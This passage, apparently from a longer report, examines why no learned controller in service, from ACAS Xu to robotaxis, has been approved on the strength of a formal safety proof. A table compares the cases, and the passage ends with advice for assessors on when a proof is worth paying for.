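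There is no public record of a learned controller in service whose approval rested on a formal guarantee, though several cases come close. The design that combines ACAS Xu networks with the original table relies on a proof, but it remains a demonstration. Collins has an agreement with the FAA, but its network only advises pilots, and the evidence came from design documents, data and tests. The bearing estimator that EASA and Collins analysed supports maintenance on the ground. Mobileye's proof covers a rule for keeping distance, but not the learned software that recognises the car ahead.

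The lack of an example doesn't show that proofs are useless, because companies can do without one for quite different reasons.

| Controller | Was a proof needed? | Could engineers have had one? | Would it have earned credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | No, because local limits and slow warming gave time to respond | For commands, yes; for temperatures, only as far as the model was right | No regulator was known to ask for one |
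| Distillation column | No, because independent protection remained | Only for an approximate model | Very little in the accident calculation |
| Loon and TCV trials | No, because the trials could tolerate a failure | Not without trusting uncertain winds or an unproven simulator | Not relevant to a trial |
| Legged robots | Not behind barriers; it could help near people | Not for walking on unknown floors | Unclear while the standard is in draft |
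| Robotaxis | It could strengthen the case | For some rules, not for the whole driver | Possibly, as part of a safety case |
| ACAS Xu networks | Not while aircraft can use the table | Yes, under narrow conditions | Not yet at the highest assurance levels |

People often confuse the first two columns. When a robotaxi company can't prove its driving network safe, other evidence has to fill the gap. The company may say that its record makes a proof unnecessary, and the record may well justify the service, but the company didn't choose to go without a proof. At Yokkaichi, the interlocks would have been there with or without a proof, so the lack of one left no comparable gap.

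If independent protection already limits the harm, an assessor should ask for tests of that protection, because money is better spent on them than on proving the policy safe. If nobody can prove the whole controller safe, the assessor can ask which small part would have prevented the worst known failures, and whether engineers could verify it. If a proof exists but the rules don't count it, the developer should agree with the regulator on what the proof would replace before paying to repeat it for every new version.
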